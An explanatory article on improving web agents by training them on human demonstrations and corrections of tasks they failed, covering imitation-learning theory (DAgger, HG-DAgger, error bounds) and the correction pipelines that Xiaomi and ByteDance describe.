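# Human demonstrations of tasks that web agents failed, and their use in further training

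## How a failed task becomes training data

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in a browser. The user describes a task, and the agent reads web pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it reports a result or runs out of steps. When it fails, its developers can record what a person does on screen to complete the same task, then train the next version of the agent on the recording.

An agent's failed attempt determines which task a person then demonstrates, and sometimes also the state (the page, with everything already clicked or filled in) from which the person starts. The failed attempt is not itself the demonstration. In the robotics paper *AdaDemo* (2024), researchers run a robot from many starting states and collect expert demonstrations only from those where it fails.

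### What the agent sees and does

MolmoWeb, an agent from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers describe the whole design in *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026). At each step, the model receives the task instruction, a screenshot of the visible part of the page, the page's address and title, and its own actions from the previous ten steps. It outputs a short "thought" in plain language and one action: click at a coordinate, type text, press a key, scroll, go back, open a tab, or send the user a message. The browser executes the action, and the cycle repeats with a new screenshot. Some agents also read the accessibility tree, a text outline of the elements on the page. The trained model that picks each action is called the policy, and the step-by-step record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

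Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded examples. Developers cut each trajectory into steps, and every step becomes one example. The input is what the agent had in front of it, and the target is the response it should have given. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, turned 2,322 successful trajectories into 16,353 examples this way, about seven per trajectory. For one example, the quantity that training pushes down is

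$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{|y_t|} \log p_\theta\left(y_{t,k} \mid y_{t,<k},\, o_t,\, h_t,\, x\right)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $h_t$ the history up to step $t$, $o_t$ the current screen, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable numbers. The target $y_t$ is the recorded response, which the model produces in small pieces of text, $y_{t,k}$. Lowering the sum makes the model more likely to produce that response in that situation.

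The training objective conditions on the instruction, history and screen, so the model does not learn to produce them. An example's history can therefore include an agent's mistake without teaching the model to make it. The objective also has no term for whether the task succeeded. The model learns to imitate whatever response the developers set as the target, good or bad, so most of the work in the loop goes into deciding which steps to use as targets.

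### The loop, from attempt to retest

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) summarizes the loop for Xiaomi's phone agent as "execute, fail, diagnose, correct, verify, and retrain". The same order fits a web agent.

After an agent attempts a task, developers need to determine whether it succeeded. Where they control the site or the machine, a program can inspect the final state. Elsewhere they often use a second AI model as the judge. Lù and Reddy give theirs the record of the run, the task and some hints about the expected outcome, and it returns success or failure. Users can also mark a run as failed, and the Xiaomi team searches its product's logs for failures after removing names, phone numbers and order IDs. Some of these verdicts are wrong, and when a success is marked as a failure, a person demonstrates a task that the agent had already completed.

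Even a correct verdict of failure does not always call for a demonstration. *BrowserForge* (2026) sorted 100 runs of a small web agent by outcome. In 9 of them, the agent correctly recognised an access wall, such as a CAPTCHA or an "access denied" page, but the judge still counted the run as a failure. A person could demonstrate little there except stopping and handing control back to the user, which is the response that the Xiaomi team trains for CAPTCHAs. For Tencent's computer-use agent *UI-Mate* (2026), a judge discards ambiguous or infeasible tasks, tasks that the starting state already satisfies, and runs in which the environment broke, before it assesses the agent's behaviour. Tencent built this filter for runs it meant to train on, but it would work just as well for failures that are to be sent to a demonstrator.

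If the developers want a correction rather than a fresh run through the task, someone must also find where the attempt went wrong. The Xiaomi annotators look for the first key error, the earliest step that caused the failure, since most later mistakes follow from it. For *CUADebug* (2026), two researchers separately examined each of 204 failed runs. They confirmed how the run ended, traced backwards to the earliest step that introduced a new causal error, and then discussed their disagreements.

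The person's contribution then takes one of three forms. In a full demonstration, the person does the whole task from its starting page. In a takeover, the person continues from the state the agent has reached and either finishes the task or hands control back. In a step correction, the person supplies the right action for one step where the agent went wrong. These forms overlap in practice. For the agent in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), an annotator in effect makes a series of step corrections during a live run. At each step the model proposes actions with its reasoning, and the annotator accepts one or overrides it with a better thought and action. The developers chose this method because correcting finished recordings revealed the model's weaknesses only after the task had failed.

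Gupta and colleagues gave paid workers a Chrome extension that captures clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and screenshots. The workers ticked off an ordered list of subtasks and left a note when a page made a subtask impossible. A reviewer then checked each recording, and the team revised or re-collected the bad ones.

A raw recording is still a poor training example. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, a typical desktop task produces thousands of low-level events. They wrote rules to combine mouse movements into clicks and single key presses into typed strings. Each action then needs a screenshot from just before it, but right before a click the cursor is already on the correct button, which reveals the answer. *OPENCUA* therefore uses a screenshot from before the mouse began to move. When *UI-Mate* finds such a leak, it substitutes an earlier frame, and it deletes the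 recording only if repair is impossible. People also make mistakes while demonstrating. *OPENCUA* keeps recordings with mistakes, but uses a model to flag wrong or redundant steps and excludes those steps from the training targets.

The recording also lacks thoughts, which the agent has to produce along with its actions. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on screens and actions alone, it completed only 4.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks. Like the *UI-Mate* team, they had another AI model write the reasoning afterwards, without changing the person's action. *UI-TARS-2* reports trying to add reasoning afterwards and giving up because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct what the annotator had been thinking. Its annotators thought aloud into a microphone instead. A training example needs reasoning that leads to the action, whether or not the annotator had it in mind,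 but a model that already knows the action can write reasoning that merely justifies it. *UI-TARS* (2025), which describes the earlier agent in the same line, therefore also had an early version of its model propose thoughts and actions without seeing the answer, and kept a thought only when its action matched the recorded one.

Developers usually mix the new examples with old ones before retraining. In the robot experiments of *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), half the mixture was shared earlier data and half was new. The UI-TARS-2 team repeats the whole cycle and periodically replaces both the task pool and the model that annotators work with, so that the data reflect the current agent's weaknesses.

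The last step is to test the retrained agent on tasks that were not used in training. Lù and Reddy used 381 test tasks that other people had written for the same sites, plus tasks on a business platform that was absent from the training data. Rerunning only the failed tasks can overstate the improvement, because an agent's actions vary from run to run and some failed tasks would succeed on another try without retraining. MolmoWeb's larger version succeeds on 78.2% of the tasks in the WebVoyager benchmark with a single attempt, and on 94.7% if any of four attempts may count. So, given three more attempts, it would complete about three quarters of the tasks it failed the first time. A team that reruns its failures therefore needs to rerun them with the old agent too.

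### A flight search that goes wrong

In an invented example, an agent is asked to "Find the cheapest nonstop morning flight from Boston to Denver on 14 March and report its price." It starts on a search form with the date already filled in. The agent (1) types Boston, (2) types Denver and (3) clicks Search. On the results page, it (4) ticks the "1 stop" box instead of the "Nonstop" box. It then (5) ticks "Morning", (6) sorts by price, (7) scrolls down, (8) scrolls back up, (9) opens the top flight, (10) opens the fare details, (11) closes them, and (12) reports $129, the price of a flight with a change in Chicago, instead of the correct answer, $184.

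Each kind of help would yield the training examples below. The person giving the full demonstration happens to notice and use a "Nonstop only" box on the search form. The takeover begins right after step 4. Every input also contains the instruction, and every target also contains a thought.

| Form | Example | History in the input | Screen in the input | Target action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 1 | none | search form, no cities | type "Boston" |
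| | 2 | person's 1 | form with origin | type "Denver" |
| | 3 | person's 1–2 | form with both cities | tick "Nonstop only" |
| | 4 | person's 1–3 | completed form | click Search |
| | 5 | person's 1–4 | nonstop results | tick "Morning" |
| | 6 | person's 1–5 | nonstop morning results | sort by price |
| | 7 | person's 1–6 | sorted results | open top flight |
| | 8 | person's 1–7 | flight page | report $184 |
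| Takeover | 1 | agent's 1–4 | results, "1 stop" ticked | untick "1 stop" |
| | 2 | agent's 1–4, person's 1 | unfiltered results | tick "Nonstop" |
| | 3 | agent's 1–4, person's 1–2 | nonstop results | tick "Morning" |
| | 4 | agent's 1–4, person's 1–3 | nonstop morning results | sort by price |
| | 5 | agent's 1–4, person's 1–4 | sorted results | open top flight |
| | 6 | agent's 1–4, person's 1–5 | flight page | report $184 |
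| Step correction | 1 | agent's 1–3 | unfiltered results | tick "Nonstop" |

The full demonstration yields the most examples, but none shows the screen where the agent made the wrong choice, because the person never reached it. If the person had taken the agent's route, one of the examples would have been identical to the step correction. Only the takeover includes a screen with the wrong box ticked, so only the takeover shows how to undo the error.

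After a takeover, developers must also decide what to do with the agent's own steps. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) lists the choices made by robotics researchers. Some train only on the person's part. Others keep the robot's earlier steps at a lower weight, and one method drops a short stretch before the takeover because people react late. In the flight search, steps 1 to 3 are correct and could serve as further targets. But if the person noticed the problem only at step 9, a rule that ignored this delay would keep the mistake at step 4 among the targets and train the model to repeat it.

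To correct the step, the person only has to find step 4 and supply one action. In *UI-TARS*, annotators also create a second example from the same error by assuming the mistake has already happened and giving the right next action from there, which here is to untick "1 stop". The loss counts only the corrected steps, so steps 5 to 12 contribute nothing. They should not contribute, because at step 12 the agent accurately read the page in front of it, and a "correction" to $184 would train the model to report a price it cannot see.

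### Ratings, advice and rewards

A demonstration contains the right action, which other kinds of feedback lack. A rating measures how well the agent did but doesn't show what it should have done. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes this distinction between evaluative and corrective feedback. Written advice can help without training the model. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), for example, stores experts' guidance in a knowledge base that the agent consults while it works.

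Reinforcement learning from success signals does not require a person to take part in each attempt. The agent tries a task several times, a checker scores the results, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. *UI-Mate* discards any group of attempts that all had the same outcome, because training relies on comparing better attempts with worse ones. A task that the agent fails every time therefore contributes nothing to training.

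### History

The loop comes from interactive imitation learning, a field within robotics and game-playing. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. They tested it on a car-racing game with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

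A human expert who has to call out steering commands for a car that another driver controls feels a lag, which makes the labels worse. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) let the expert take the wheel instead, which is where the takeover method comes from. Robotics teams still work this way. In *RoboCopilot* (2025), a person steps in when the robot fails, and the policy trains on what the person did. A browser mostly sits idle between actions, so the lag matters much less, and correcting single steps afterward is more practical for web agents than it was for cars.

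At first, people recorded demonstrations for web agents without reference to tasks the agents had failed. For *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers thought up tasks on 137 real websites and recorded themselves doing them. The researchers checked all 2,411 recordings, discarded 61 and cut stray steps from 187 of the rest. One of the models they fine-tuned on the data got about half of the individual steps right on new tasks and completed 7% of the tasks. *Towards Internet Scale Training for Agents* calls collecting human demonstrations on hand-picked sites the "predominant approach" to training web agents. By January 2025, annotators for *UI-TARS* were correcting errors that its agent had made.

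## What imitation-learning theory predicts

Someone who demonstrates the flight search well never sees the results page with "1 stop" ticked. An agent trained only on good demonstrations therefore has no example of what to do on that page and is more likely to make a mistake there than on the search form. A second mistake can lead it to a page even less like those in its training data. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts is called covariate shift.

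Returning to a familiar page does not fully remove the mismatch for a language-model agent, because its input includes the history. MolmoWeb's model receives its actions from the last ten steps, so a wrong click stays in its input for ten steps. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied coding agents that learn from a stronger model. The study converted attempts by both into vectors and found that the mismatch grew over the course of an attempt.

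### How errors grow with the length of a task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (wasted or harmful). Let $\pi^*$ be the policy of the expert, meaning the person or program that the agent imitates, let $\pi$ be the trained policy, and let $J$ be a policy's expected total cost. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that the trained policy picks a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. Then

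$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The probability of at least one mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$, and one early mistake can spoil all $T$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. For a 20-step task and an error rate of 2% per step, the bound is $0.4 \times 20 = 8$ spoiled steps.

Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. But 8 spoiled steps is the worst case, in which the agent makes all its mistakes on the first step. If the agent instead had an independent 2% chance of a mistake at every step and could never undo one, it would spoil about 3.7 steps on average and complete about 67% of its attempts without a mistake.

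Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measure $\varepsilon$ on the states that the trained policy itself brings about. Data from such states are on-policy, and data from anyone else's path are off-policy. They also define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The bound becomes

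$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The proof replaces the expert with the trained policy one step at a time. Each of the $T$ replacements raises the cost by at most $u$ times the chance of a wrong action at that step. With $u = 1$ and the same numbers as before, the total extra cost is at most 0.4 steps.

How much this helps depends on $u$. In the flight search, the expert can untick the wrong box with one click, so $u$ is small. But if the agent emails the wrong person, the expert can't take the message back, and every remaining step may count as spoiled. In that case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound returns to 8.

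The comparison of 8 with 0.4 also slightly favors the second bound, because it uses a 2% error rate for both. The agent's own path includes messier pages, where the right action may be harder to learn. If the agent erred on 10% of the states it reached, the second bound would be 2.

### DAgger and HG-DAgger

DAgger is a procedure for getting that error rate down on the agent's own states. It has five steps:

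1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any initial policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, run some attempts with the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step, the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner acts otherwise.
3. For every state $s$ in those attempts, ask the expert for the right action, $\pi^*(s)$, whichever of them acted.
4. Add these pairs of states and actions to $\mathcal{D}$, and train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $\mathcal{D}$.
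5. After $N$ rounds, return whichever policy does best on validation data.

The simplest version sets $\beta_1 = 1$ and every later $\beta_i$ to 0, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations and the learner acts alone after that.

In the failed flight search, the expert would label all twelve steps. The labels for steps 1 to 3 would match the agent's actions, and the label for step 4 would be "tick Nonstop". From step 5 on, each label would be the next move back towards the filter, either unticking "1 stop" or first leaving the flight page. At step 12, the expert would go back to the results instead of reporting $129, as the agent did.

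The guarantee for DAgger is the $uT\varepsilon$ bound plus a constant that does not grow with $T$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the loss of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, over the states from all rounds. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's proof requires roughly $uT$ rounds, about 20 in the example, with unlimited attempts in each. With only a few attempts per round, the number of rounds they prove sufficient grows with $u^2T^2$. They also assume a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Large neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. A team that collects one batch of corrections and retrains once is using DAgger's idea but is far from meeting the theorem's conditions.

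HG-DAgger, the human-gated variant, lets the person decide when to act:

1. Collect ordinary demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the policy while a person watches.
3. When the person judges that the agent has left the safe states, they take control. They keep it until the situation is safe again, then hand it back.
4. Record the person's actions only while they have control.
5. Add the recordings to the dataset, retrain on everything, and repeat.

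Each recorded example pairs what the agent could observe with what the person did. Kelly and colleagues point out that the person may have acted on information that the agent lacks. The dataset includes nothing from the stretches that the agent handled well. It also omits the step where the agent went wrong, unless the person took over just before that step.

The method depends on the person noticing trouble quickly, and Kelly and colleagues call it unsuitable where people cannot. A wrong tick in a list of filters is harder to notice than a car leaving the road, and the agent's later steps look competent. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, add that constant watching is tiring and that nobody knows in advance how many corrections an agent will need. They still prefer takeovers to labels added afterwards, because someone labelling a recorded robot movement cannot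 tell whether their correction is too large or too small. That problem matters much less in a browser, where most actions are a choice of what to click or type.

### What each kind of human input adds

In a full demonstration, the person's choices determine which pages appear in the data, so the data stay off-policy and the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound applies. That may be acceptable if the agent failed because it had never seen anything like the task. An agent that does not know how a site's multi-city search works will probably make several mistakes in a row. Correcting one leaves the others in place, whereas a demonstration covers the whole procedure.

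A takeover shows the agent how to recover, so it can reduce the agent's error rate after a mistake, where plain imitation provides no examples. It does not change $u$, which depends on the task and on how well the expert recovers. Most of the benefit comes from examples near the start of the takeover. In the flight search, four of the takeover's six examples have the same screens as examples in the full demonstration, and only the history differs.

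Lauffer and colleagues note that switching to the expert partway through an attempt loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because the states after the switch are no longer the learner's. The benefit is that the attempt gets finished, so a program can check whether it succeeded. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, use the same arrangement but also have the teacher model label the learner's earlier steps. A person who took over would have to go back and label those steps by hand.

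A step correction teaches the agent to avoid the error. It looks the most like a DAgger label, since it pairs a state that the agent reached with the expert's action. But DAgger labels every state the agent reaches, even those where it acted correctly, whereas a reviewer who corrects only the first key error labels only states where the agent was wrong. Keeping the agent's correct steps as targets would supply some of the missing labels.

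### A defence of plain imitation

The quadratic bound starts from a given error rate per step. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra started instead from the number of demonstrations, and found that the length of the task need not matter. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, restate the result for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. Up to logarithmic factors, the trained policy falls short of the expert's total reward by at most

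$$\frac{R \log B}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, and $B$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, the bound is the same for 5 steps as for 50.

The result relies on the logarithmic loss, which supervised fine-tuning also minimizes. The log-probabilities of a recording's actions sum to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so training fits entire recordings, and the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in an attempt shrinks as recordings accumulate. In the older bound, that chance could grow with every extra step. Foster, Block and Misra also showed that, for the same number of labelled trajectories, no interactive method does better in general.

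Counting trajectories favours demonstrations, however, since a trajectory with one corrected step then costs as much as one with twenty demonstrated steps. Li and Zhang count labelled steps. Their version of DAgger lets the agent attempt a task, picks one state from the attempt at random, asks the expert for the right action there, and updates the policy at once. If one corrected step costs $C$ times as much as one demonstrated step, this method has the better guarantee when

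$$C \ll \frac{R}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$, like $u$, measures how much one mistake can cost when the expert takes over afterwards. If $R = 20$ and $\mu = 1$, corrections are worth buying as long as each costs well under 20 demonstrated steps. If a mistake is fatal, $\mu$ equals $R$ and corrections have no advantage, because Li and Zhang assume that a correction costs at least as much as a demonstrated step.

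Li and Zhang also construct a problem in which a mixture of demonstrations and corrections beats either alone. The expert usually drives along a cliff edge and occasionally drifts onto a safe slope beside it. A wrong move on the edge is fatal, while one on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never enters. A learner with only demonstrations therefore gets stuck in the rest area, and a learner with only corrections keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. Demonstrations that cover the edge, plus a handful of corrections in the rest area, are enough to match the expert. This is probably the most relevant of the theoretical results, because web agents usually have demonstrations before anyone collects their failures, but Li and Zhang designed the problem to show the mixture's advantage.

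The defence of plain imitation also assumes that some policy available to the learner matches the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and shows that the trained model's error, by the paper's measure, can exceed that of the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps. This holds for every training objective that adds up a loss over steps, including those used in interactive methods, so corrections alone do not remove the problem. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that this kind of mismatch may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data. A small model imitating a person from screenshots is unlikely to be able to match that person exactly.

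People also make mistakes while demonstrating. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when the learner sees only a corrupted version of the expert's policy, learning from fixed demonstrations can require resources that grow exponentially with task length, and that interactive learning avoids this. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a gap between the two for an interactive algorithm that knows how the expert is corrupted. Developers rarely know this about their annotators' mistakes, which weakens the argument for human corrections.

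### Training only on failures

If every new example comes from a failed task, the training data no longer resemble the tasks that users bring. For example, an agent trained on takeovers that all begin by undoing a filter may learn to untick filters even when it has ticked the right one. DAgger avoids this by also labelling the steps the agent got right and keeping the data from all earlier rounds.

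Question answering provides evidence of a similar effect. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either that a model would get wrong or without a model present. Training on questions written to fool the model usually improved results on other questions of that type, but worsened them on a diverse collection of other test sets. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) summarizes earlier work in which models noticeably improved on their errors after a few rounds of such data collection, but many problems remained. The analogy is imperfect because these questions were meant to fool the model, while a web agent's failures can come from ordinary use.

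Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the new data do not cover, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *VLA-OPD* (2026), robot models trained on fixed recordings got better at the target tasks, but their success on some other tasks fell almost to zero. Training on the models' own attempts, called on-policy training, largely avoided this. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model's output probabilities on the new task from their starting values, and that on-policy training moves them less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise concludes that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it uses on-policy data.

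Those results don't make a case for human corrections, because in reinforcement learning the model produces the actions as well as the states, so training reinforces actions it was already fairly likely to take. A human correction starts from the agent's state, but its target is often an action to which the model had given a low probability, and learning it may change the model a lot. The usual practice of mixing in older data is still a sensible precaution.

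### Knowledge that the agent cannot see

A person may also act for good reasons that the agent cannot observe. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the example of a person who steers around an obstacle that the robot cannot sense. The robot learns to make the detour even when nothing is there. On the web, a user might pick the second of two saved addresses because they have moved house. The recording shows only a click on the second address, so the agent may learn to prefer second addresses.

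Reviewers also have an advantage over the agent because they know how the failed attempt ended. If two links looked equally promising and the agent chose the one that led to a dead end, "click the other link" is right only in hindsight. A better correction might be to go back after reaching the dead end.

According to *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), an on-policy learner that uses its whole history can match the expert's average performance if that history eventually reveals the facts hidden from the learner and early mistakes are recoverable. Off-policy methods struggle to do so. In the saved-address example, neither condition holds if the site never shows which address is current and the parcel has already shipped. The right demonstration for that task is to ask the user.

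### What is left to measure

To choose between demonstrations and corrections for a real web agent, developers would need several numbers that cannot be derived from theory. One is $u$, which they could estimate by letting a person take over after a wrong action and comparing the result with an attempt in which the action was right. $u$ probably varies a lot between a search form and a checkout page. Developers would also need the agent's error rate in the states it reaches through its own actions, and the effect of retraining on tasks it could already do.

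The most important number may be $C$, because the dispute over plain imitation is partly about how to measure human effort. Correcting a single click can take a long time if someone has to read twelve screens to find where the correction belongs. An experiment can therefore favour demonstrations if it gives each method the same number of trajectories, or corrections if it gives each the same number of labelled steps. It would be more useful to compare the methods using the same hours of human work.

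## Reports from teams that run the loop

Two companies have described in detail how people correct their agents. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (September 2025) covers an agent that works in browsers, on desktops and on phones. Xiaomi's *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (June 2026) covers one that operates apps on phones, tablets and car screens. The two teams have people step in at different times. ByteDance's annotators watch the agent work and override its next action if it is wrong. Xiaomi's annotators start from a failed attempt and look for the step that caused the failure.

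Three other teams recorded people doing whole tasks, in a browser for MolmoWeb and across desktop applications and websites for *OPENCUA* and *UI-Mate*. None of them describes choosing tasks that its own agent had failed, but their methods are relevant because recording a person doing a failed task raises the same problems.

### Correcting a finished failure

Xiaomi collects failed attempts from production logs of what the agent did for real users, automated regression tests that rerun tasks to catch new versions that have got worse, and gated rollouts that give a new version to a limited group before everyone gets it. The logs are probably the most valuable because they contain the tasks people actually ask for, but they also contain people's data. Even after the team has removed names and numbers, a screenshot can show a home address or a private message, which is harder to find automatically.

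The team runs its agent mostly on hundreds of real phones and dozens of real tablets, and supplements these with simulated phones. Many commercial apps detect simulated phones and won't run on them, so interruptions such as expired logins and payment checks rarely occur there. Developers of web agents have a similar problem with sites that block automated browsers.

An annotator replays the failed attempt, finds the first key error, and enters the right action with a short reason. The annotator corrects only that step, which keeps the cost down.

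*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* lists nine fields for each record. For the failed flight search, they might look like this:

| Field | Flight search | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | find the cheapest nonstop morning flight | input |
| Index of the wrong step | 4 | marks where the history ends |
| Current screenshot | unfiltered results | input |
| Action history | type "Boston", type "Denver", click Search | input |
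| Agent's original action | tick "1 stop" | history in recovery examples |
| Error type | wrong filter | presumably for sorting errors |
| Corrected action | tick "Nonstop" | target |
| Annotator's reason | the user asked for nonstop flights | explains the error |
| Quality-check status | passed | presumably keeps out bad corrections |

The team also keeps the agent's wrong action, but only as history. A separate set of examples starts from the page that action led to, and the target is a step that helps the agent recover from the mistake.

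Xiaomi treats repeated actions the same way when it cleans trajectories made by another company's agent. If that agent taps an unresponsive button four times and then goes back, Xiaomi keeps the taps in the history but uses only going back as a training target. Deleting the taps would remove the evidence that the agent was stuck.

The rule of one correction per failure works best when a failure has one cause. Suppose the agent in the flight search also tends to confuse the basic fare with the fare that includes a bag. Correcting the filter does not reveal this, because the failed attempt never reached the right flight. The team sees the second weakness only after it retrains the agent and the agent fails again. Xiaomi expects something like this, and writes that the loop moves on to harder errors as the easy ones disappear.

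A correction to a recording is also untested until someone carries it out. If the annotator says "tap the other button", nobody sees what the other button does. Xiaomi includes verification in its summary of the loop and a quality check in its record, but does not explain what either involves. The team could reset the task and try the corrected action on a regression test, but generally not on a user's own account.

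### A teacher model that takes over

People correct the first error, but an AI model (the "teacher") supplies the recoveries. At each step of a task, the teacher reads the screenshot, the history, the goal and the action taken by the agent being trained (the "student"), then scores the action and writes an explanation of the score. If the score stays below a threshold for several consecutive steps, the teacher takes control for a limited number of steps, gets the attempt back on a workable path and returns control to the student.

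This is the takeover arrangement from HG-DAgger, with a model in place of the person. Because it needs no human attention during the run, Xiaomi can use it on far more attempts than annotators could watch. The team logs the teacher's scores and which model took each action, so it can find the stretches where the student went wrong and the teacher diagnosed the problem and recovered.

The teacher and the annotators are likely to catch different failures. A student that keeps tapping the same spot gets a run of low scores, which triggers a takeover. In the flight search, the agent chooses the wrong filter at step 4 and then acts sensibly on the wrong results page. If the teacher's scores take the earlier error into account, they could stay low, but if they depend mainly on the current page, the teacher would give one low score followed by eight acceptable ones and never step in. The annotator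 has an advantage here because they know the final answer was wrong.

The teacher's mistakes are another risk, because its recovery actions become training targets and Xiaomi does not describe a person checking them. Returning control to the student does at least show whether it can continue from where the teacher stopped.

### Teaching the agent to stop

For some failures, the demonstration should end before the task is finished. A person recording a purchase would solve the CAPTCHA, enter the payment code and continue. An agent trained on that recording would learn to attempt both steps itself, but it should return control to the user.

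Xiaomi collects the data for this separately from its corrections of failures. It has about 5,000 samples covering 14 kinds of interruption, into which it grouped more than fifty causes seen in use. Each kind has its own response:

- At a CAPTCHA, the agent stops and asks the user to complete it.
- At a payment check, it stops before the password, fingerprint or text-message code.
- When an app asks for access to the camera or location, the agent leaves the choice to the user.
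- If a search finds nothing, it abandons that part of the task and either skips it or tries another route.
- If the user needs to do only one step, the agent pauses and resumes afterwards.
- It closes advertisements and unimportant pop-ups itself.

The agent stops by using an action called "Fail", which includes the type of interruption and a reason. The model can therefore learn to stop from examples, as it learns any other action. The action also helps developers see which runs need correction. A run that ends in "payment check" needs it only if no payment page was on screen.

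The closest test of this behaviour is a group of 16 tasks in RealMobile, Xiaomi's own benchmark. In seven, the agent has to refuse something costly or irreversible, such as buying a music subscription or deleting an account. In the other nine, it has to recognise that a goal is impossible, such as cycling from Beijing to New York. The agent completed 43.8% of these tasks, its lowest result across the benchmark's four areas. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro each completed 62.5%. These tasks mostly test judgement about the request, though, so an agent could do badly on them and still stop at every CAPTCHA.

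### Overriding the agent while it works

ByteDance's annotators work on live tasks in a virtual computer or a browser sandbox, where they accept or replace each action that the latest version of the agent proposes. The system carries out the chosen action, and the annotator sees the result before choosing the next one. The interface streams the screen, completes commands as the annotator types, and shows where coordinates are on the screen.

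The results go into supervised fine-tuning. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes a wider loop in which every new trajectory first passes or fails a quality check. Those that pass join the fine-tuning data. The rest go into continual pre-training, an earlier and broader stage in which agent recordings are a small part of a large data mixture. The team then retrains the model, uses the improved version to produce the next batch of trajectories, and refreshes the annotators' tasks.

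The annotators' approvals are useful data too. In the flight search, an annotator would accept steps 1 to 3, replace "1 stop" with "Nonstop" at step 4, and continue to the end. All of those steps could become targets. Xiaomi's record of the same failure has only one corrected step as a target, so it lacks the approvals that DAgger would include.

ByteDance calls its data "strictly on-policy", which is only partly right, because the annotator and the agent together determine which pages appear. The more often the annotator overrides the agent, the less the pages resemble those the agent would reach alone, and the closer the run is to an ordinary demonstration. ByteDance does not publish the share of overridden actions, which would show how close its data are to on-policy.

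Overriding also stops the mistake from happening. The team criticizes ordinary demonstrations because models trained on them "never encounter or correct their own mistakes". But when an annotator blocks the wrong tick at step 4, the page never appears with "1 stop" selected, so the agent learns to avoid that mistake but gets no example of recovering from it. Annotators could deliberately let some mistakes through and then repair them, although the published procedure does not ask them to. Mistakes that annotators miss will also provide a few examples.

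### Which is the better use of an annotator's time?

For UI-TARS, ByteDance corrected failed attempts after they had ended. The UI-TARS-2 team abandoned this method as "fundamentally offline and inefficient" because nobody could intervene during an attempt. Xiaomi still chose the method nine months later. Neither company compared correcting attempts afterwards with intervening during them, so "inefficient" is the UI-TARS-2 team's judgement.

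Whether it is better to correct an agent live or to review its failed attempts afterwards probably depends on how good the agent is. If it gets 2% of its steps wrong, a live annotator judges about 50 proposals for every one they override. Someone reviewing a failed 20-step attempt looks at no more than 20 screens to find one error, and can skip the successful attempts if a program can filter them out. If the agent gets a third of its steps wrong, the live annotator makes a useful correction about every three steps, while most of a finished failed attempt shows pages the agent should never have reached. ByteDance's objection therefore weakens as the agent improves.

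This comparison counts only corrections. The 49 accepted proposals also have some value, though less each time the agent repeats something it already does reliably. The comparison also assumes that the program identifies failures correctly. If it sends the reviewer many successful attempts marked as failures, much of the advantage disappears.

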